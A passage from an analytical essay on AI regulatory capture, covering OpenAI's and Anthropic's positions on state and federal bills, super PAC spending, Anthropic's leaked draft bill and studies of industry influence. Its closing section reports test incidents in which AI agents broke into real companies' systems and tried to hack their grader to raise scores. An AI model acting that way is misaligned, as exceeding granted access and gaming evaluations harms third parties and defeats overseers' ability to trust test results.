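Seven months later, OpenAI proposed its voluntary federal partnership, which included relief from what Fortune (2025) quotes it as calling "overly burdensome state laws". In 2026 it embraced state laws under the name "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that if states pass matching laws, they can create a national standard while Congress delays. This strategy is sensible, but OpenAI could also have pursued it in 2024. By 2026 both the danger and the laws had changed, and the laws required much less than SB 1047.

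Amodei wrote in his August 2024 letter that Anthropic also preferred federal regulation, but that Congress was unlikely to act in time. The two companies reached opposite conclusions about the bill.

The complaint about drafting has more merit, because SB 1047's critics found real problems in its early versions. The trade groups pointed out that the bill covered any model that performed as well as one trained with a certain amount of computation in 2024, although nobody could say exactly which models those were. The bill also required developers to certify their safety judgements under penalty of perjury. A company that objects to wording should be able to say what wording it would accept, and should view the bill more favourably if legislators adopt it. Anthropic did both, but OpenAI's letter, written after the August amendments, proposed no changes to the text.

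But many of Anthropic's requests went beyond drafting. It wanted a less strict law that would limit the state's power to punish carelessness before anyone got hurt. In 2026 it asked for a government power to block dangerous models, a much stronger form of intervention before harm. Anthropic says the risks became clearer in between, and the 2024 letter did predict that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years. That prediction makes the change look less opportunistic, though Anthropic has yet to show that it will support a bill containing such a power when one comes to a vote.

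### Did anyone accept new duties?

SB 315 is the best example of a law that added to what its corporate supporters already had to do. Both companies had published safety plans before, but neither California nor New York required them to pay an independent auditor to check whether they followed those plans. The law applies to companies of their size and exempts small ones, so it gives them little protection from startups. It may raise costs more for a large competitor that has neglected its safety programme, but the law is meant to make such companies do that work.

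For Anthropic, SB 1047 is a second, weaker example. The amended bill would still have added compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement, and linked liability to the quality of a company's safety plan. Anthropic helped remove some of the bill's enforcement powers, then judged that the amended version was probably worth having.

Corrosive capture fits OpenAI's record up to 2025 better than entry-barrier capture does. OpenAI worked to lighten the EU's rules, opposed the strict California bill, and offered substitutes for the mild one. Its support for audits in 2026 fits less neatly, unless it hoped that matching laws across states would set a standard it could easily meet. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois lawmakers towards a "de facto" national standard. Such a standard would save companies money, but it could also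 become an argument against stricter state laws.

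## What do political spending and private drafting show?

Companies write to legislators knowing that reporters may read the letters. Executives' donations and the drafts that staff share confidentially with congressional offices are a better guide to what a company wants when fewer people are watching. By this measure, both OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of their public positions in 2026. OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against a co-author of a law that OpenAI supported, and Anthropic circulated a bill weaker than the framework it had published four months earlier.

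### Lobbyists and super PACs

Companies that lobby the US government must report their spending every quarter. For 2024, OpenAI reported about $1.76 million and Anthropic about $720,000, while Meta reported more than $24 million. The reports list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not what they asked for, so readers can't tell whether a company wanted to strengthen or weaken a bill.

Election spending is easier to interpret. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each.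 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, puts Brockman's share at $25 million.

The network's fundraising total depends on what one counts. NOTUS reported the committee's own figure of $125 million for the second half of 2025, which included affiliated nonprofits. Federal filings for 2025 showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Gifts to nonprofits may explain part of the gap. One of these nonprofits, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation and doesn't have to name its donors, as Citation Needed notes in its profile of the network.

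Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The tracker lists this gift at $20 million, along with another $30 million to the nonprofit from undisclosed sources. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because a group that can pay for its research and advertising with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

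When the tracker was compiled, two of Meta's own committees, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant, and others had spent $1.9 million, including on state races in Texas and Illinois. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $60 million in political spending by big technology and AI corporations, of which $50.1 million went to Leading the Future and $6 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

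The two AI networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Also in June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the RAISE Act into federal law.

Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, and Leading the Future also answers to other donors. OpenAI had also endorsed only the softened law that the governor signed, not the stricter version that Bores had sponsored. Even so, the spending fits corrosive capture, because someone who wanted more laws like the RAISE Act would be unlikely to pay to end its author's career.

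Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for stronger rules, which a company that simply wanted weak rules would not do. But the gifts don't show whether Anthropic is sincerely concerned or is trying to use regulation to keep competitors out.

Andreessen's donations to this network deserve the same scrutiny as those from OpenAI's president. Andreessen accused the big companies of wanting a government-protected cartel, then became one of the largest donors to a campaign to remove state AI rules. He may well believe that those rules hurt startups, but his firm also invests in the industry they regulate.

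### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections and gained little. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

In July, Leading the Future still had $31 million in reserve, and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) suggested the biggest spending might lie ahead. Instead, the networks pulled back. Sledge analysed the election filings in late October and found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centre construction.

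Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race in November. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

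These results make it hard to argue that the industry bought the new Congress, but a super PAC can influence legislators without winning elections. Leading the Future copied its model from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of such groups' power comes from legislators' fear of them. A legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid an advertising campaign leaves no record. Legislators presumably fear these groups less now, since most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losing candidates, according to White.

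### The fight over preemption

Preemption, Leading the Future's main goal, was in dispute before the network existed. In June 2025, a Senate draft would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed it, arguing that AI would change too fast for a ten-year freeze, and asked for a national transparency standard instead (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Its supporters kept trying, and Amodei says Anthropic put a lot of money and effort into stopping several later attempts.

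OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in March 2025 and raised preemption of those laws again in its 2026 federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the framework described preemption in far more detail than how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but an agency may need years to write standards and find qualified assessors. Unless the bill delays preemption until the federal system works, companies would spend those years under neither set of rules.

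Preemption also became a condition of a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill. Their June 2026 draft would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

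Anthropic's June framework accepted preemption of state laws only by a strong federal law. OpenAI wanted one national standard, so the two companies could have supported the same bill, but only OpenAI was willing to accept light federal rules in place of state laws.

### The federal bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, and set standards and licensing for those evaluators. Its October version would still have overridden the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that govern frontier AI.

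Separate bipartisan talks in the Senate had offered the best chance of a law that year, but by September the negotiators disagreed about how far to go (Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress.

By early December, Congress had three main proposals before it, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, though it still set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, the kind of licensing Altman requested in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. All three would let the government block dangerous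 models. None would override stronger state laws, so the leading bills left out Leading the Future's main demand. The group had also lost most of its contested races.

### Anthropic's private draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Under the draft, officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only where they foresaw an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

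Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how the government would go about it:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department, certify their own competence and periodically examine a company's models. The company may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
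2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. Commerce petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case that the model is dangerous.
4. The court decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator. It must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

The word "imminent" could exclude some serious dangers. Suppose tests show a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning to make one. The risk is grave and foreseeable, yet a judge could reasonably find that no attack is imminent. If the developer then published the model's weights, a later court order could not recall them.

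Amodei says that everything Anthropic has advocated in private matches its public proposals. The draft differs from those proposals in several places.

| | Public proposals, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | Significant risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
| Dangers that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | The first three |
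| Private evaluators | Need government authorisation and follow set standards | Register and certify themselves |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework | Overridden on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Later changes | Policymakers can start lightly and tighten the rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

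Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The draft addressed automated AI research elsewhere, and Hashim considers both that and the draft's rules on company security improvements on the FRONTIER Act. The draft's treatment of evaluators is a bigger problem. It would have replaced state evaluation rules, including the Illinois auditor standards that Anthropic had just supported, with a federal system in which auditors vouch for themselves.

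### The critics and Anthropic's defence

Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Any company that can choose and pay its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one. The ban on payment by result would not prevent this, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to write a favourable report even without a bonus.

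Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would have required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He added that only Congress could have strengthened the rules later, because the draft would have overridden state laws and left Commerce unable to set standards.

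Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces with his own objections. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. He said the preemption wording was too imprecise and that Anthropic would revise it. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut a model down. Keeping that role for states would answer much of the complaint about Illinois.

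He defended the other clauses more firmly. He noted that the damage and casualty figures came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. California's SB 53, however, uses those figures to define which risks a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft would have used them to decide when the government could intervene. They may be too high for that purpose, even if they are sensible for planning requirements.

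Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the dangerous work stops before the employer can contest the order. He wanted the same for AI models, with a quick appeal to the courts, because some AI disasters could be impossible to undo.

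### Amodei's admission

Amodei gave his own account in early December, in a long post on X replying to a critic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) printed a full translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏*. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes, which were making the text look like a complete bill and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He also said he had never read the draft. He had told his team to go ahead after congressional offices asked for the framework in legal form, but he said the draft was not a serious push to pass a bill. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

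He had done something similar for SB 1047 in 2024. He says he spent hours a day on that bill for several weeks, and even read the economics of political self-interest to test the charge of regulatory capture. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics mostly apply the idea to AI in a way that makes no sense.

His later description of the draft as less than a first draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's initial defense of it. When the draft leaked in October, a spokesperson said that it represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026)).

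Amodei hadn't read the draft, so it is poor evidence of his motives. It is better evidence about Anthropic, because congressional staff deal with the company's policy team far more often than with its chief executive, and they couldn't have known that he would disown a clause two months later.

Amodei still defends the court procedure, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models is never forced to be rigorous and may approve more than it should, while one that must justify itself in court will prepare better cases. This may be true of some agencies, but it wasn't true of the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress could also make an agency give reasons without having a judge decide the whole matter afresh. It could let Commerce block a model at once, require a written explanation, and give the developer a hearing within days.

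### Protection from the government

Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge involved. In mid-2026 the Trump administration intervened against its Fable 5 model without a law designed for this. Mowshowitz writes that the intervention showed officials can already, in practice, take a model down first and argue about it later. He calls the method terrible and thinks its first use permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology.

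Such a system is de facto licensing, because developers can release only what officials will tolerate. Since no statute defines what that is, the system could become a worse barrier to entry than a formal licence. A company with contacts in the White House can find out in advance what officials will allow, which a startup usually can't do.

David Sacks had been attacking Anthropic since 2025, and Amodei says that parts of the government were hostile to the company partly because it had fought for regulation. Anthropic's draft would have barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, leaving the court as the only route to a suspension. Cimino said that the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls, so it is unclear how much the draft would have protected the company.

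Hashim and Mowshowitz both think fear of the government shaped the bill. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. That fear explains the court procedure well. It could even explain the self-certified evaluators, since a hostile Commerce Department might license only evaluators who would do as they were told. It doesn't explain why the draft overrode state laws, because the states had not mistreated Anthropic.

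### A compromise, or a weak bill by choice?

Cimino explained the preemption by writing that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. Obernolte's long search for a Democrat suggests that this was true, at least while Republicans controlled Congress.

Anthropic had also bargained this way before. Amodei says that SB 53 started from stronger ideas, including an earlier draft by Anthropic, but that its author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral or supportive. If he is right, the large companies had something close to a veto over California's law. His account is more direct evidence of industry influence than anything in the legislature's analysis, but he is a participant with a reputation to defend, and he doesn't name the other company.

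But a wish to compromise can't explain the weakest parts of the federal draft. The FRONTIER Act, which included standards and licensing for evaluators, already had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, so Anthropic didn't need to offer less than Obernolte had accepted.

Amodei's own explanation is haste, which might account for a failure to set standards for evaluators. It is a less convincing explanation for a clause that directs judges to weigh the developer's losses. Someone at Anthropic, or working for it, thought about what a blocking order would cost the company and added some protection. Corrosive capture and fear of an unpredictable government both explain that clause better than haste does, but they are difficult to separate because a company with either motive would want the same wording.

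Corrosive capture is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's actions that year taken as a whole. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, three times as often as Illinois requires. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53. If Congress had passed the October draft as written, it would probably have overridden the Massachusetts proposal too.

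## What have systematic studies of industry influence found?

Researchers have looked for patterns beyond individual leaked drafts and donations by interviewing policy experts, labelling news reports, reading companies' submissions and counting the sources in public comments. Most of their findings point towards corrosive capture, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. But the studies mainly record attempts at influence, and some of their methods could have missed entry-barrier capture.

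### What policy experts feared in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of these experts were American. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

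Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss and how they see it, came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence over academics came up in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9. The experts worked from a list, so these counts reflect which methods they recognised, not how well each one works. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, though the super PAC network Leading the Future started the following year.

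Most interviewees feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to seek protection through regulation. That reason no longer holds, because the leading companies now have plenty of revenue to protect. The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about startups that want to train a frontier model from scratch, but it doesn't apply to a well-funded laboratory or an open-weight developer a few months behind.

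A former congressional staffer described a motive that falls between the two kinds of capture. Large companies may want a law that requires what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 would fit this description. Such a law can be weak for the company that asks for it and still give that company an advantage over less careful rivals.

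Most of the experts did not think that US policy was already captured. They spoke before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws, and before OpenAI asked for relief from state rules, so they had few results to judge. They also disagreed about what the public interest was, so two of them could agree on everything a law did and still disagree about whether it was captured. Together they named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

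The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. They looked for a range of political views, but people who favour regulation will naturally worry more about weak rules than strict ones. People outside the companies also have to infer much of what the companies want.

### Safety research as an argument for waiting

Several of the experts' examples of agenda-setting involved the companies' own safety policies. They worried that voluntary schemes, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the starting point for any law. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, develop this worry into an argument about how safety research can hold back regulation:

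1. A company promises to add safeguards if tests show that its model has become dangerous.
2. The promise is only reassuring if the tests are good, so the company presents them as rigorous science.
3. When legislators propose binding rules, the company says that the science of testing is too young to write into law.
4. Governments and academics then help to develop the science, sometimes with the companies' money, and their involvement makes the voluntary promises look more credible.

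Yew and Judge quote OpenAI calling the science of risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023. They also quote Amodei, who wrote about SB 1047 in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The second and third steps don't necessarily contradict each other, because a test can be good enough to warrant caution from a company but not good enough to justify a fine. The combination is certainly convenient for the company, though, because it leaves the company to decide what the test results mean.

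What a company does when the science improves also matters. If Anthropic had raised the point only to delay regulation, it would probably have kept raising it. Instead, it gave SB 1047 qualified support that same year and said in 2026 that the risks were clear enough for binding rules. NetChoice's objection to the Illinois audits fits the pattern better. It relied on the lack of auditing standards, although a law requiring audits is one of the most likely ways to get those standards written.

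Yew and Judge say they are not calling the safety techniques ineffective or their stated purposes false. They picked examples to illustrate an argument and didn't count how often companies use safety research to support a law. Their work describes how safety research could delay regulation but doesn't measure whether it has.

Their closest link between a request and a law concerns open-source software. In 2021, Google asked the European Union to make clear that the AI Act did not apply to such software, and the final Act exempts many open-source systems, though not high-risk ones. But other companies also wanted an exemption, and small developers benefit from it too. This sequence doesn't show that Google caused the exemption or that the exemption harmed the public.

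### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the industry's tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. After ten months of weekly meetings and a review of earlier research, they sorted the tactics into 27 mechanisms. These include lobbying, private meetings, the revolving door between government and industry jobs, ignoring existing laws, exaggerating what AI can do, and "playing victim".

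The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that colleagues had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from 24,629 Google News results from periods around the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits, between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by headline, and took a sample from each period. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms across the 100 articles.

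| | 25 articles from the forum | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Average per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation is red tape | 28% | 11% |

Lobbying was more than ten times as common in the articles that researchers had already noticed and shared. Neither figure measures how much lobbying the companies did, because both depend on what reporters discovered, what editors published and which articles the researchers selected. Such counts miss influence that stays secret, and they can include a clumsy, failed attempt several times.

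The total also depends on who does the labelling. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on some but not all mechanisms for 44, and on none for 35. One reader, for example, labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of the government, but after discussion the team limited that label to explicit threats and removed it from the article. Discussing every disagreement made the labels more consistent, but another team could easily have reached a total well above or below 249.

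Many of the instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires influence on policymakers. For example, a company that ignores copyright law may harm people without changing any policy. Breaches and strained readings of existing law were the most common category after attempts to shape public debate. The choice of articles probably raised that category's count, because the headline filter included "antitrust" and the names of Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. The filter also included "OpenAI" but not "Anthropic", so the results provide little information about Anthropic.

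The arguments in the articles are more useful for telling the two forms of capture apart. In 49 articles, the researchers found arguments that they thought served to justify capture. They grouped these into 11 types, nearly all reasons to avoid, soften or postpone regulation. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. None of the 11 was the argument that critics attribute to Altman and Amodei, that AI is so dangerous that the government must strictly control who builds it.

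This is evidence of corrosive capture, but weaker evidence than it seems. The readers were looking for arguments that excuse capture, and they might not have counted a chief executive's call for strict rules as one. They could have labelled it "ethics washing", their term for presenting oneself as a protector of safety while doing little about it, or they could have overlooked it.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs and can't show that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than their count can support. The AI Accountability Lab's public summary, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reports "249 cases fitting capture patterns", which readers could easily mistake for 249 captured policies.

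### Do companies win because they know more?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that safety rules for AI have enormous potential for capture. The argument is theoretical, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Rules for new technologies are open to capture.
2. AI safety is especially exposed because it is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few large companies hold most of the power.
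3. Powerful organisations will use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly.
4. The rules will then protect those companies and harm smaller developers and the public.

The history of other industries strongly supports the first step, but the second has weaker support. As Olson argued, a handful of companies can organise more easily than millions of consumers, but only if the companies want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on SB 1047 and on the Illinois liability bill, and Anthropic has quarrelled with much of the industry over open-weight models.

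High stakes could also make capture harder, because Stigler's theory depends on voters not noticing what a rule costs them. AI regulation gets a lot of attention, and Longterm Wiki, which summarises Metcalf's paper, puts public support for it at 62 to 79 percent in surveys. That attention didn't help Leading the Future in the 2026 elections. Public attention protects less well against changes to technical definitions, which hardly any voters will read.

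The last step of Metcalf's argument has the biggest gap, because complexity and concentrated power would help companies weaken a safety law just as much as turn it against competitors. Metcalf gives legislators a good reason to be cautious, but doesn't show that strict rules are more likely than weak ones.

If companies control regulators by supplying technical information that nobody else has, their submissions should contain more evidence than other people's. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests this using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. It excludes short comments and mass campaigns, which leaves 2,664 comments, and uses a language model to find the sources that each one cites.

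In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly linked to websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave some of the formal work to the groups that represent them.

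Tran and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. They had expected businesses to rely more on their own work, as earlier research had found in public health. In the paper's discussion, they write that businesses refer to their own research most often, which contradicts their results. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

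These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence in public comments, but they don't show that companies lack an advantage in information. A company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and the researchers left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put most of its technical material. The nine experts who worried about information in the 2024 interviews mostly worried that companies were withholding it, and a company doing that would also cite little. The study also counts any firm that commented as a "business", so the frontier companies are only a small part of the group.

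The study also doesn't track whether the comments changed the final rules. Tran and colleagues explain that earlier research on that question is mixed. Yackee, who argued that the losers in policy fights tend to allege capture, has also found with colleagues that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

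### Which form of capture, and what harm?

This research supports corrosive capture better than entry-barrier capture. Most of the experts feared weak rules, the arguments in the news were mostly against regulation, and the claim that the science is too young is an argument for delaying regulation. But the evidence mostly covers the industry as a whole up to 2025, when Google, Meta and the trade groups were at least as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic. It largely predates the stricter requests that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026. None of these studies was designed to test whether those two companies wanted strict rules in order to exclude rivals, so the studies were less likely to find evidence of entry-barrier capture.

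None of the studies traces a company's influence through a change in policy to a measured harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) fill part of this gap with a mathematical model in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Each decides how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both.

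An example with invented numbers shows how a minimum safety standard can backfire. Suppose that without any rule, a developer that neglects safety ends up with a product rated 4 out of 10 for safety, which is too low to sell well. The developer therefore does more safety work, and the finished product reaches 7. If a law then requires the company that adapts the system to reach at least 6, the developer can neglect safety again, because the other company has to do the work of reaching 6 and a product rated 6 sells well enough. The law has then lowered the product's safety from 7 to 6.

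*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, says that this can happen when weak rules apply only to the companies that adapt a system. Well-chosen standards for both companies can instead improve both safety and performance, because each company can rely on the other to do its share.

Google and Microsoft lobbied the European Union for roughly the arrangement that backfires in the model. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 gave this arrangement as an example of what capture could look like. The model gives reason to think it could harm the public as well as save the developers money. But the model covers only incentives and uses no data on real companies, and the final AI Act did place duties on developers of general-purpose AI.

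To prove the whole sequence from request to outcome, researchers would need to know who asked for a change, what legislators would have done otherwise, and what happened to safety or competition afterwards. California's SB 53 would be a good place to start because the legislature's records show which clauses changed, but not who requested the changes. However, the law is too recent for anyone to have measured much of its effect.

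## Can sincere concern be told apart from self-interest?

Lobbying records show what a company asked for, but not whether its executives believe their own warnings. Dated public statements can help show whether they do. If the companies invented the danger to get favourable rules, we would expect their leaders to have begun warning about it only once they had something to protect, and other technology companies with similar interests to have joined in.

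### Who was afraid, and when

Some AI executives were warning about the technology before they founded their companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The Obsolete Newsletter, which in late 2024 collected executives' statements about extinction, reports that Elon Musk had been warning of it for more than a decade. Amodei says he started working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had his own company.

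Early warnings can also serve self-interest. One reader of the newsletter objected that Altman's record also fits someone who played up the danger to raise money for OpenAI, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Altman did play it down. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI doesn't mention extinction. The newsletter's author thinks OpenAI gained more than anyone from the hype, but guesses that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015.

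The timing of the change fits poorly with the charge of entry-barrier capture. A company that used fear to obtain strict rules should have issued its strongest warnings in the summer of 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. But Altman had become quieter by then, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

Most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the danger, although they could easily have warned of extinction if such talk were good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried", though by September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology.

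They had reasons to be reassuring, so executives' reassurances need as much scrutiny as their warnings. The newsletter cites a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which describes how Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

Some of the best-known warnings come from scientists with no AI company to protect. Yoshua Bengio stayed in academia when many of his colleagues joined large technology companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, warned that AI systems might take over within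 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

Other eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think Bengio and Hinton are wrong. But the fear of AI clearly didn't originate in a lobbying department, and a critic who says it did has to explain why Bengio and Hinton share it.

### Models that left their tests

In 2026 the argument began to include events that had already happened. The agents in the OpenAI incident broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

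Other companies had similar, less severe incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Meta had opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so it had no obvious reason to help make a case for strict rules.

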